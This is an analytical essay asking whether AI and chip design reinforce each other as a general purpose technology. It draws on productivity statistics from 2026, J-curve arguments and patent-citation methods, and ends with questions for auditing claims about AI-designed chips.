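If AI fits the model, it should show wide use, continued improvement, invention in the sectors that use it, and a return flow, in which those inventions lead to better AI. The usual definition of a general purpose technology leaves out the return flow. Economists often conclude that AI meets this definition. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), for example, judge in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to meet all the criteria. They may well be right, but a technology could meet all of them without leading to inventions that improve it.

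AI use is wide but shallow. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published by Fortune in December 2026, reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing fast but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

There is some evidence of invention in the user sectors. Acharya, Shao and Xu find that companies that adopt AI increase their research and development but not their capital spending, and become more productive. Innovational complementarity predicts this, although studies of this kind have to rule out that companies adopt AI because they were already about to expand their research.

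There is less evidence of a return flow. Carollo and colleagues list chips among the products in which AI has prompted more innovation, but AI could do that just by making chips more profitable to sell. The return flow in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model works through this kind of incentive. Users' inventions increase what a better core technology would earn, so its maker works harder to improve it, even if the users discover nothing that helps the maker do so. People who expect AI to accelerate itself through chip design usually mean that AI helps engineers work out how to make a better chip. This is a knowledge channel, and it needs different evidence from the demand channel that works through incentives.

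### A method of invention

The case for a knowledge channel begins with the economist Zvi Griliches's 1950s study of double-cross hybridisation, a technique for breeding high-yielding corn. Breeders could use it to produce a different variety for each locality, and later to improve other crops, so Griliches called it the invention of a method of inventing.

Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that learn from data, may be both a method of invention and a general purpose technology. They think this combination is rare. An industrial robot that repeats a fixed movement is neither. A robot that senses its surroundings and reacts to them, such as a self-driving car, might become a general purpose technology, but it doesn't change how researchers work. Software that interprets brain scans changed how neuroscientists work, but it has little use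 elsewhere. Their older examples include digital computing and, most clearly, the optical lens, which gave people spectacles but had its largest effects through the microscope and the telescope.

A general method of invention makes a knowledge channel more likely because it helps many research fields at once, including some that supply AI inputs. A technology that improves research in physics, mathematics and engineering can improve those inputs in several ways that a technology that improves only retailing cannot.

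Still, the argument doesn't establish that the return flow exists. Hybrid corn is a counterexample. The method gave farmers better corn, but that corn could improve breeding only by earning money for seed companies, which is the demand channel. Much of what AI helps to invent may be like corn in this respect.

Cockburn and colleagues also describe how the return flow could fail. Deep learning needs large datasets, and companies have a strong incentive to keep theirs private. This could divide each sector's data among rivals, slow invention there, and reduce the spillovers back to deep learning. Chip-making looks vulnerable because companies guard their designs and factory data closely.

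Cockburn and colleagues' evidence concerns the spread of AI to other fields. Papers on learning algorithms shifted markedly towards applications after 2009, which suggests that other fields were taking up the method but doesn't show that they contributed to AI in return. Cockburn and colleagues write that the dynamics of technologies that are both general purpose and methods of invention are "poorly understood".

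### Why the gains may arrive late

If AI is a general purpose technology, its benefits might take years to appear. Electrification is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, which drove each machine through belts. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, so that managers could arrange the machines to suit the work instead of the shaft. The economic historian Paul David described this history in 1990, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) write in *The Productivity J-Curve* that the change took a generation. A chip company that buys AI tools but keeps its old sequence of handoffs may be in a similar position to those early owners.

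Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that official statistics can make the delay look worse than it is. To benefit from a new technology, companies have to retrain staff, redesign processes and develop new products. These investments produce intangible assets that national accounts mostly miss.

Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year. It adopts a new technology and moves ten people to training and redesign. Output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign is worth what it cost, the company is still producing as much as before, but statisticians don't count a tenth of its output. Later the ten people return to their old work, and with the better process the company makes 115 units. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point. That overstates the improvement, because statisticians count the extra output but not the intangible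 asset, the better process, that helped produce it. On a graph, the measurement error first dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. It disappears in the long run, once companies build intangible assets at a steady pace.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a company's market value rises by more than its visible investment, they treat part of the difference as the value of new intangibles. They calculate that, with this adjustment, the level of American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. These differences built up over many years. Between the two dates the gap widened by about 0.3% a year, which is useful but modest. Most of it came from software and, to a lesser extent, computer hardware, while the effects of AI were still small.

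The method assumes that investors value companies correctly, which is a weakness when applying it to AI now. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the method counts the excess valuation as hidden capital, and the adjusted figures show productivity gains whether or not they exist.

We also can't use history to predict how long a general purpose technology will take to raise productivity. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares how the American economy reacted to electricity and to information technology. Electrification spread more broadly, but the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era. There are few past cases, and almost any lag between a few years and half a century has a precedent.

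### Reading the productivity figures of 2026

US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. A separate release (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives the same average annual rate since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the business cycle before the pandemic. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a much higher annual rate for the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures are volatile. In manufacturing, which includes chip factories, the rate was only 0.3%.

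The evidence that AI caused the higher growth is weak. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far, and that the recent improvement probably reflects changes that happened before generative AI spread.

The most detailed case against AI as the cause is *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It attributes the rise to companies that kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and later let their numbers shrink. Output has grown at about its old pace since then, with far fewer added hours of work. Growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicted which industries slowed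 their growth in hours or which became more productive. A San Francisco Fed measure of total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including machinery), which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. This is difficult to reconcile with an estimate by Acharya and colleagues that companies adopting AI raise the national figure by about 1.5% in a typical year after adoption.

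CSIS has a good explanation for the years it covers, but its detailed industry data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much long or complex work. More recent data show a possible effect in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, against 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). However, the sector's output per worker has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, against 1.2% in the whole economy, so it grew about six times as fast in both periods. Installing expensive computers in data centres also raises output per worker without making workers better at their jobs.

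Even a perfect measure of national productivity would be of limited use for detecting the feedback loop. Chip design and AI research employ few people. If they made up half a percent of the economy and AI made them 20% more productive, national productivity would rise by only 0.1%, too little to distinguish from the usual noise. A productivity boom in law firms and call centres could raise the national figure much more, but it would affect AI progress only through the money it earned. National figures in 2026, whether weak or strong, are therefore poor evidence for or against the loop.

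### When delay becomes an excuse

The J-curve can fit nearly any productivity figure. Low growth can be read as a sign that companies are still investing, and high growth as a sign that the investments are paying off. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who had helped to develop the theory, argued that the American economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The first official figure was 2.2% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). (The Decoder points out that Brynjolfsson also co-founded an AI consulting firm.) In October, Messer (2026) argued in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the boom had not reached the data and wouldn't until companies stopped cutting costs and started building. Both arguments rely on a delay, but they put the economy in different phases in the same year.

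The gains may also be small rather than delayed. The Richmond Fed quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who considered the tasks that AI models were meant to do and found it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". If he is right, waiting longer will not make the gains large. Anyone who argues that large gains are delayed therefore needs to make a prediction that differs from Acemoglu's and can be checked before those gains arrive.

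One check is whether AI's effects appear in the expected order. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another Federal Reserve paper, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) expect better and cheaper AI to come first, then investment and adoption, and only then productivity. They suggest watching whether productivity in the industries most exposed to AI rises relative to productivity in the least exposed. So far they see fairly steady trends in both groups. A relative rise would be evidence that AI is affecting productivity, though they caution that the exposed industries may have been following a different trend anyway.

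CSIS makes another useful comparison, with the early years of the personal computer. From 1987 to 1995, computers were common in offices but productivity growth was modest. The present looks similar, except that hours of work were rising then and are falling now. This difference isn't decisive, because a technology that replaces workers could reduce hours. But if AI were doing that, hours should have fallen most in the industries most exposed to it, and up to 2024 they hadn't.

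The delay is easier to estimate for chips than for the whole economy. Given how long it takes to design, make and correct a chip, any effects of the AI design tools of 2025 should be visible in chips on sale by about 2028. Companies may need some extra time to reorganise. But if companies that use these tools heavily are still getting no more improvement from their research budgets in 2030 than companies that don't, delay will be a poor explanation for the lack of a difference.

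### Who pays for better chips

Graphics processors show how strong the demand channel can be without the knowledge channel. From the late 1990s, people who wanted more realistic video games bought chips that could do many simple calculations at once, and their spending funded one faster generation after another. Neural networks happen to need the same kind of arithmetic, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. In the terms of the Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model, gamers were a user sector whose spending improved the core technology for another sector, though they contributed nothing to the theory of neural networks.

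AI companies now provide the demand for chips that gamers used to provide, on a much larger scale. Spending on data centre construction has reached almost four times its 2021 level, according to S&P Global, while spending on other structures has hardly changed. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports that AI may be behind about a third of US economic growth. That figure depends on how one treats imports. Soto and colleagues find that imported computers and parts offset much of the investment in some quarters. Whether chips are imported hardly matters for the feedback loop, because they run AI equally well wherever they are made.

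The demand channel is weaker than the spending suggests, partly because some of the money goes on higher prices. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as an increasingly tight constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it, and memory prices have climbed because production can't keep up with demand. For now, extra demand makes some computation more expensive, and it will make computation cheaper only if manufacturers expand production or find better designs.

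The other complication is that much of the investment responds to expected future demand as well as current demand. AI revenue spent on chips is part of a feedback loop, but money from investors who hope for later revenue comes from outside it and is more like a loan against the loop's future revenue. If that revenue disappoints, the investment will stop, however good the chips are.

To separate the two channels, researchers can compare improvement in chips with the money spent on research. Demand increases the research budget, while AI assistance should increase what each dollar of the budget achieves. A made-up example shows the difference:

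| | Research spending | Chip improvement per year | Improvement per 100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| More demand, no AI assistance | 150 | 60% | 40 |
| AI assistance, no extra demand | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The chips improve fastest in the case where AI did none of the design work, so an observer who looked only at chip performance would draw the wrong conclusion. Real data are harder to interpret. Research gets harder over time, so improvement per dollar would normally fall, and AI assistance might appear only as a slower fall. Higher production also lets factories learn from practice, which can make chips cheaper without any help from AI. A convincing case for the knowledge channel would therefore need both the budget figures and the engineers' records of what the AI did.

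### The loop that already existed

Engineers were using computers to design computers long before machine learning. At the start of the 1970s, engineers still drew much of a chip's layout by hand, and technicians cut the patterns out of sheets of plastic film. In 1973 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released SPICE, a program that predicts how a circuit will behave before anyone builds it. During the 1980s companies began to sell software that placed components, routed wires and turned written descriptions of a circuit into logic gates. Engineers used this software to design faster chips, which could then run better design software. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many for any team to lay out by hand.

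Computers helped to design computers through nearly the whole period that Bloom and colleagues studied, from 1971 to 2014. This was a closed loop with a knowledge channel. Chips improved at a fairly steady rate throughout, even though research effort rose enormously, so the loop kept progress going but didn't accelerate it. The historical estimate of diminishing returns in hardware already includes this help, so a forecaster who adds a bonus for it to that estimate counts it twice.

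An AI tool's contribution to a chip does not measure how much the feedback loop has strengthened, because the tool may replace software that contributed just as much. Suppose hardware improves by 35% a year and conventional design software accounts for 5 percentage points of this. If AI tools replace that software and also contribute 5 points, hardware still improves by 35%. Engineers could truthfully report that AI was essential to every new chip, even though the rate of improvement had not changed. If the AI tools contribute 8 points instead, growth rises to 38%, and only the extra 3 points count as strengthening. The comparison should also allow for improvements in the conventional software, since its makers would have kept developing it without AI.

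The same subtraction applies to the demand channel. Buyers of personal computers, phones and games were already paying for chip research, so AI revenue strengthens the channel only by the amount it adds to what they would have spent without AI.

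## Tracing the loop in patent citations

Company budgets and engineers' records are mostly private, but patents are public. Each patent cites earlier ones, so researchers can map these links in a patent citation network and use it as a trace of knowledge passing between fields. If AI helps people invent better chips, patents on chips should cite patents on AI more often. If chip inventions also give AI researchers new ideas, patents on AI should cite patents on chips more often too.

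To test this, a researcher chooses a definition of an AI patent, defines the other fields by their patent classes and counts the citations in both directions. The researcher must then divide each count by the number expected from the sizes of the two fields, allowing for recent patents that nobody has had time to cite. The last step is to compare the results from several periods.

### What counts as an AI patent?

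AI patents are spread over many classes, and researchers have no agreed way to identify them. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) applied four definitions to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

| Definition | How it identifies an AI patent | Patents found | Growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The text contains a term such as "neural network" or "machine learning" | 54,145 | 377% |
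| Science citations | The patent cites at least one research paper on AI | 178,004 | 91% |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | Keywords combined with patent classes | 158,652 | 302% |
| US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) | A machine-learning classifier reads the text and citations | 595,047 | 107% |

Only 1.37% of the patents that fit at least one definition fit all four. AI made up about 3% of US patents in 2019 on the narrowest definition and 17% on the broadest. Growth accelerated under the keyword and WIPO definitions but slowed under the other two, so a researcher could report either an AI boom or a slowdown from the same patent office's records. The keyword count also changed between versions of the study. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, an earlier version, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) found 67,187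 patents, about a quarter more than in the published version.

The broadest definition also misclassifies many patents. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 40.5% of the patents the USPTO classifier labels as AI are actually AI patents, and that the classifier finds only 37.5% of all actual AI patents. Such errors can make a strong link between fields look weaker. For example, if chip patents cited genuine AI patents three times as often as expected and mislabelled ones exactly as often as expected, the measured ratio would be about 1.8 instead of 3 with 40.5% of the labels correct.

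Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the same hand-labelled examples and raised these two figures to 97.0% and 91.3%. They tested it on labelled examples held back from training. Many of the non-AI examples came from a random draw of other patents, which are probably easier to recognise than borderline cases, so the model's accuracy on ordinary patents may be lower. The model is still the better tool, and it finds 876,668 American AI patents between 1976 and 2023.

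Both of these definitions count AI hardware as AI, and a more accurate classifier doesn't solve that problem. Hardware is one of the three largest branches of AI patenting in both countries that Fang and colleagues studied. If a new chip patent cites an older patent on an AI chip, the citation counts as knowledge passing from AI to chips, when one chip designer has actually learned from another. Researchers who study chips should therefore remove the hardware branch from the AI side. They should also use at least one narrow and one broad definition, and put little weight on a trend that appears under only one of them.

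### Counting in both directions

Other fields are easier to define, because patent offices sort inventions into detailed classes. In the system that the American and European offices share, H01L covers semiconductor devices and G03F covers lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. But since 2023 the offices have been moving parts of H01L into a new class, H10, so counting only H01L will show a false decline in semiconductor patenting.

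Knowledge moves in the opposite direction to a citation. When a chip patent cites an AI patent, the chip's inventors may have learned something from AI. To see whether this happens unusually often, researchers can calculate:

ratio = citations from chips to AI / (all citations that chip patents make × AI's share of citable patents)

The number in brackets is how many citations AI patents would receive if chip patents cited earlier patents at random. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why this baseline is needed.

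| | Chips citing AI, period 1 | Chips citing AI, period 2 | AI citing chips, period 1 | AI citing chips, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All citations made | 20,000 | 30,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Cited field's share of citable patents | 1% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Expected citations to that field | 200 | 1,200 | 200 | 960 |
| Actual citations to that field | 100 | 1,800 | 160 | 480 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

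Citations from chip patents to AI patents rise 18-fold, mostly because chip patents make 1.5 times as many citations as before and AI's share of the patents they could cite is 4 times as large. These two changes would produce a sixfold increase even without a closer connection between the fields. The remaining factor of three comes from the rise in the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5.

In the other direction, from AI patents to chip patents, the raw count of citations triples while the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.5. AI inventors are therefore drawing relatively less on chips, even as chip inventors draw more on AI. The raw counts alone would make both halves of the loop appear to be getting stronger.

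Recent patents complicate the calculation because they have had little time to attract citations. Using the keyword definition of AI patents, Hötte and colleagues found that AI patents from the 1990s were cited an average of 14 years later, compared with 4 years for those from the 2010s. The gap arises mainly because the data stop in 2019. AI patents are younger than most, so calculating their expected citations from AI's overall share of citable patents gives too high a number.

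A fairer method is to calculate the expected number separately for each age of patent. Suppose that in period 2 chip patents make 10,000 citations to patents less than five years old and 20,000 to older patents, and that AI patents make up 8% of the newer group and 1% of the older one. The expected number is then 800 + 200 = 1,000 instead of 1,200, and the ratio is 1.8 instead of 1.5. Period 1 needs the same correction. A simpler option is to count only citations to patents up to ten years old in every period.

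The ratio is usually far below 1 for two different fields, since patents mostly cite their own field. Kim and Magee (2017), in *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains*, calculated a similar ratio for every pair among 29 technologies in eight periods from 1976 to 2013. In any one period, only 2% to 9% of pairs had more citations than random citing would produce. Their ratio combines citations in both directions, so it can't test for a loop, but it gives a good idea of what values are normal. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 between AI and chips might mean more than a steady value of 1.2 between batteries and fuel cells.

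Relying on two periods can also mislead, because 30 of the 51 pairs that exceeded random citing at least once moved above and below that level over time. A rise from 0.5 to 1.5 would be much more convincing if it continued for several periods.

### Chips for AI and chips designed with AI

A chip patent may cite an AI patent because the chip is designed to run AI faster, even if AI played no part in designing it. Inventors of such chips have to explain what neural networks are and how they calculate, so they naturally cite AI patents. These citations are evidence that AI creates demand for chips, which nobody doubts. The easiest mistake to make with these data is to treat them as evidence that AI helped to design the chips.

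Bernama's *New Anaqua Report Reveals Surge In AI Semiconductor Patent Filings* (2026) gives figures from Anaqua, a company that sells patent-management software. Over five years, patents involving both AI and semiconductors grew by 114%, and semiconductor patents overall grew by 78%. This growth may not mean that AI is speeding up chip invention. Munoz (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Semiconductor Patent Landscape*, explains that chip-makers and cloud companies are filing more patents because AI workloads strain conventional chips' cooling and memory. Patents involving AI also make up only about 1.2 times as large a share of all semiconductor patents as they did five years earlier (2.14/1.78).

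Patent classes distinguish fairly well between hardware built for AI and AI that helps develop hardware. A chip built to run neural networks usually belongs in G06N 3/063, which covers electronic hardware for them. Class G06F 30/27 covers computer-aided design that uses machine learning, whether the product is a circuit or an aircraft wing. Circuit design has its own classes, from G06F 30/30 to 30/398, which include placing components, routing wires and verification. A patent in both G06F 30/27 and one of these classes probably describes machine learning that helps design circuits. For lithography, a researcher could look for patents in both G03F and a machine-learning class such as G06N 20/00.

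People still have to read a sample. Some patents mention that "a neural network may be used" just to widen the legal claim. Others belong in both groups, because they describe a machine-learning method for designing AI chips. If readers check 200 of the selected patents and find that 140 describe AI doing real design work, the selection is about 70% accurate, give or take 6 percentage points. They should also read some patents outside the selection, because examiners don't always assign every class that fits.

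Suppose readers in the invented example sort the citations from chips to AI by what the citing patent describes:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From patents on chips for running AI | 60 | 1,500 |
| From patents on designing chips with AI | 40 | 300 |
| Expected citations to AI | 200 | 1,200 |
| Ratio, all citations | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ratio, design patents only | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The rise has shrunk from threefold to 25 percent. Nearly all of the original increase came from people inventing chips for AI. The change in the design ratio might still matter, but it is small, and a different definition of AI could easily reverse it.

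Even a patent on AI-assisted design shows only that someone invented a method. One has to examine an AI chip to learn whether the method helped to make it.

### How widely AI's influence spreads

Many patent studies ask whether AI has the traits of a general purpose technology, especially wide use, and they often measure this with the generality index. To calculate it, researchers find the share of citations to AI patents that comes from each other field, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from 1:

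generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If all the citations come from one field, the index is 0. If half come from one field, 30% from another and 20% from a third, the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. With nine fields, the index is highest when each supplies an equal share, which gives 0.89.

Whether AI looks unusually general depends on how one measures generality. Using the broadest patent categories, Hötte and colleagues found a generality index of 0.81 for AI patents under the keyword definition, 0.77 under science citations, 0.76 under WIPO's definition and 0.73 under the USPTO classifier. These scores are high, but US patents as a whole score higher, which isn't surprising for a group that covers every technology. When Hötte and colleagues instead counted how many different classes cite an average patent, AI patents scored higher than patents overall under all four definitions.

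Generality also reveals very little about a feedback loop, because it measures how widely AI's influence spreads, not whether the fields it influences improve AI in turn. If only chip patents cited AI patents, the index would be 0, even though AI might be transforming the field that matters most to its own progress. AI could also score close to the maximum because patents for toys, tractors and medical devices all cite it, even if none of those inventions improves an AI input.

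The history of electricity gives another reason for caution. Patent measures still haven't settled whether electricity was a general purpose technology after eighty years, so they can't be expected to settle AI's status after ten. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s, and in 2004 they rejected the view that electricity was one. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) used different patent measures for electrical and electronic technologies from 1860 to 1930 and found that electricity did qualify. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) makes the more basic objection that patent statistics are the wrong way to study productivity. Its analysis of Swedish industry found that electrification clearly raised energy productivity in branches that used electricity for several purposes.

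### Do citations predict later invention?

The best evidence that citation counts are related to later progress comes from *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016), which studied 1.8 million US patents. In the paper, a field is upstream of the fields that cite it. The paper used older patents to measure how often each field cited every other field in each of the ten years after an invention. It then multiplied these rates by the number of patents that the upstream fields had recently produced, to predict how many patents each field would produce in each year from 1995 to 2004.

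For example, patents on chemical coatings and patents on nuclear and X-ray technology appeared at similar rates from 1975 to 1984. Coatings relied heavily on a branch of chemistry, while nuclear and X-ray technology relied heavily on electrical measurement and testing. From 1985 to 1994, patenting grew much faster in that branch of chemistry than in electrical measurement and testing. After 1995, patents on coatings grew twice as fast as patents on nuclear and X-ray technology.

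Across 36 fields, the predictions accounted for 55% of the differences in patenting. This figure overstates how well the method works, because large fields tend to stay large regardless of what happens upstream. When Acemoglu and colleagues removed each field's usual size and the changes common to all fields in a year, the predictions accounted for 14% of the remaining differences. A field whose predicted patenting was 10% above normal produced about 8.5% more patents than normal, or 3% to 4% more when they divided technology into 353 finer classes. The effect is still substantial, so a lasting rise in citations from chips to AI would deserve attention.

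Acemoglu and colleagues also tested whether demand, rather than knowledge, could explain the pattern. They checked whether growth in downstream fields, which cite a given field, predicted its patenting as well as growth in upstream fields, which it cites. Upstream growth mattered more. The check works because in most pairs of linked fields, one cites the other much more than the reverse. It would work poorly for AI and chips if there were a strong loop between them, because AI would then be both upstream and downstream of chips.

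The predictions are also about patent counts, which may track research spending more closely than technical progress. AI-assisted chip patents could surge while chips improve at an ordinary pace, as happened when chip research effort rose 18-fold after 1971.

*Technology networks* looks directly for loops in the citation network, meaning groups of technology classes that reinforce one another's inventions. At the start of its data, classes inside the group produced about twice as many patent applications as classes outside it, and by 2011 they produced ten times as many. The loop may have caused the faster growth, but growth could also have drawn classes into the group, because a class with many patents has more chances to cite and be cited. Closed loops are also very common if one counts weak links, so a loop between AI and chips would be unremarkable in itself. In the last of Kim and Magee's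 periods, more than three-quarters of all pairs of technologies had at least one citation between them.

The network should cover the whole world, because AI and chip-making are concentrated in different countries. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, built a global network from patent citations to work out how countries should divide their research spending. They conclude that a planner who cares about long-term growth should favour fields at the centre of the network, but that this matters less for a country that gets much of its knowledge from abroad. A study of one country could miss a loop that runs from an American AI laboratory through a Dutch lithography company and a Taiwanese factory. It could also miss links between rivals such as the United States and China. Fang and colleagues found that American and Chinese AI patents continue to cite each other despite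 political tensions, and that Chinese inventors rely more on American work than American inventors do on Chinese work.

A few large companies can also produce a trend by themselves. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (Emer, Gallo and colleagues, 2026) maps who worked with whom on AI, biotechnology and semiconductor patents from 2020 to 2024, among the 500 most cited inventors and the 500 most cited organisations in each field. Inventors formed tight teams in all three fields. Among organisations, a small number of companies had most of the partnerships, and 52 of the 500 accounted for half of the links in AI, compared with 82 in semiconductors. Citations were also more concentrated among AI organisations than in the other two fields. The study covers collaboration within each field, so it doesn't show whether knowledge passes from AI to chips. But given this concentration, repeating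 any citation study without its largest companies would be a useful check. IBM alone holds between 5% and 9% of the commercial AI patents in the study by Hötte and colleagues, and it has a long history of designing chips, so a change in how its lawyers cite IBM's own patents could look like a change in the relation between AI and chips.

### A test for a two-way loop

The best model for a test of the whole loop comes from economic history. Joel Mokyr has argued that modern growth began when theoretical knowledge, such as physics, and applied knowledge, such as engineering, started to improve each other in eighteenth-century Britain. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) tested this with about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles at the time were often short summaries of about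 55 words, so they contain more information than modern ones.

Books of that period have no systematic citations, so Koschnick used a language model to compare texts. He measured how much applied works drew on theory, how much theoretical works drew on applied knowledge, and how innovative each work was compared with earlier and later ones. He then estimated an elasticity for each group, which is the percentage by which its works became more innovative when they drew 1% more on the other kind of knowledge. The loop is positive only if both elasticities are above zero. He compared works in the same subject and year, so a general rise in innovation couldn't produce the result.

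In the early seventeenth century the relationship was neutral or negative. It turned positive around 1740, which roughly matches the timing in Mokyr's theory. To test whether this was just a change in writing style, Koschnick repeated the analysis for 14 unrelated subjects, including poetry, drama and travel writing, and found no similar pattern. He also had a language model rewrite every title in simpler words, which hardly changed the main results.

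A similar study of AI and chips could compare chip patents from the same class and year to test whether those that draw more on AI are more innovative, then do the same for AI patents that draw on chips. Comparing against other fields would be particularly important, because terms like "neural network" have spread through all kinds of patents. If food packaging patents show the same pattern as chip patents, the likely explanation is that AI terms are fashionable.

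One difficulty with this design is that people who draw on other fields may simply be better inventors. Koschnick found that fellows of the Royal Society and university-educated authors were more likely to do so. He reasonably reads this as showing how knowledge crossed between fields, but such authors might have written more innovative books anyway. Similarly, chip companies with the best engineers may be the first to adopt AI. A stronger test would follow the same companies or inventors before and after they gained access to an AI tool.

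The other difficulty is that a positive loop can be very weak. Koschnick's elasticities show whether knowledge that crossed from one field to the other was useful there. He notes that they don't measure how much new knowledge people produced. Positive elasticities in both directions would therefore show that AI and chip research help each other, but progress could still be slowing down.

No single patent study described here measures citations in both directions between AI and semiconductors, separates AI-assisted chip design from chips made for AI, and tracks the results over time. The data and methods are available, so a small research team could realistically do all three.

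### What patents can't show

The most immediate limit is delay. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after it is filed, so most of those filed since about June 2025 are still secret. Decisions on applications take longer, and Acemoglu and colleagues allowed five years for reviews to finish. The studies' data are older still, ending in 2019 for Hötte and colleagues and in 2023 for Fang and colleagues. Patent evidence in late 2026 is therefore almost no help in studying the AI agents that chip designers began to use in 2025.

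Companies also keep many inventions secret. A patent on a new transistor is worth having because a rival's copy is visible under a microscope. It is much harder to tell from a finished chip whether a rival used a particular AI method to lay it out, so a company that patents the method reveals it and may gain little protection. Companies are therefore especially likely to leave AI-assisted design methods unpatented.

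Many citations don't reflect learning. American law requires applicants to disclose any relevant earlier work they know about, and a patent can become unenforceable if they don't, so lawyers have a reason to cite too much. At the European Patent Office, examiners add all the references to other patents, which the inventor may never have seen. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the text of patents with the research papers they cite, and found that the cited papers were less closely related to the invention in countries with a strict disclosure duty. Still, Kim and Magee point to a survey of research managers that found citations a noisy but reasonable guide to who learned from whom. It would be sensible to run the same citation study on both American and European patents and see whether the results agree.

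Comparing texts avoids some of these problems and can connect chip patents to AI research papers, where researchers publish many of their algorithms. Rose and colleagues built a language model for this purpose and tested whether it could pick out the five papers a patent cited from a list of thirty. But they trained it partly on patent citations, so it isn't a fully independent check. The delay is no shorter either, since half the papers cited in their data were at least eight years old when the patent came out.

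More seriously, people can use a technology without citing it. An engineer who saves a month by having an AI agent write verification tests has no reason to cite the patents behind the agent, just as earlier engineers didn't cite SPICE whenever they simulated a circuit. The effect of chips on AI is even harder to see in citations, because AI developers benefit from better chips by buying them, which doesn't produce a patent. Citations from AI to chips record only the rarer cases in which an AI inventor builds on an idea from chip design.

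The 29 technologies in Kim and Magee's study include integrated circuits, electronic computation and photolithography. Manufacturers use photolithography to make integrated circuits, and engineers used computers to design them throughout the period from 1976 to 2013. Yet neither photolithography nor electronic computation ever had more citations to or from integrated circuits than random citing would produce. Solar cells and camera sensors did in all eight periods, because their materials and structures are similar to those of integrated circuits. A citation study in those years would have missed the loop that existed between computers and chips, so a low citation ratio between AI and chips today is weak evidence against a loop.

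A high ratio wouldn't show how strong the loop is, because a citation doesn't record how much time or money an invention saved. A table of citations between fields also can't serve as the feedback matrix, whose largest eigenvalue determines whether growth is explosive. Acemoglu and colleagues scale their table so that the entries for each citing field add up to 1, and any table scaled this way has a largest eigenvalue of exactly 1, however weak or strong the real feedback is. The scaling does no harm in their study, which compares fields with one another and leaves the overall strength in a separate constant. But a forecaster needs that constant, and estimating it requires measurements of how much particular AI tools have improved particular chips.

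## Auditing the cases of AI-designed chips

Few measurements of this kind exist, and most come from the company that built the AI tool or the chip. News reports also use "AI-designed" for everything from a slightly smaller multiplier to a complete processor. Five questions make the cases easier to compare:

1. Which stage of the design did AI do?
2. What did the company or its critics compare AI's work with?
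3. Who checked the result?
4. Does the result exist in silicon?
5. What would have happened without AI?

Published comparisons often don't answer the last question. A company might report that an AI layout has shorter wires than its engineers' layout, but not what those engineers could have done with better conventional software or another month of work.

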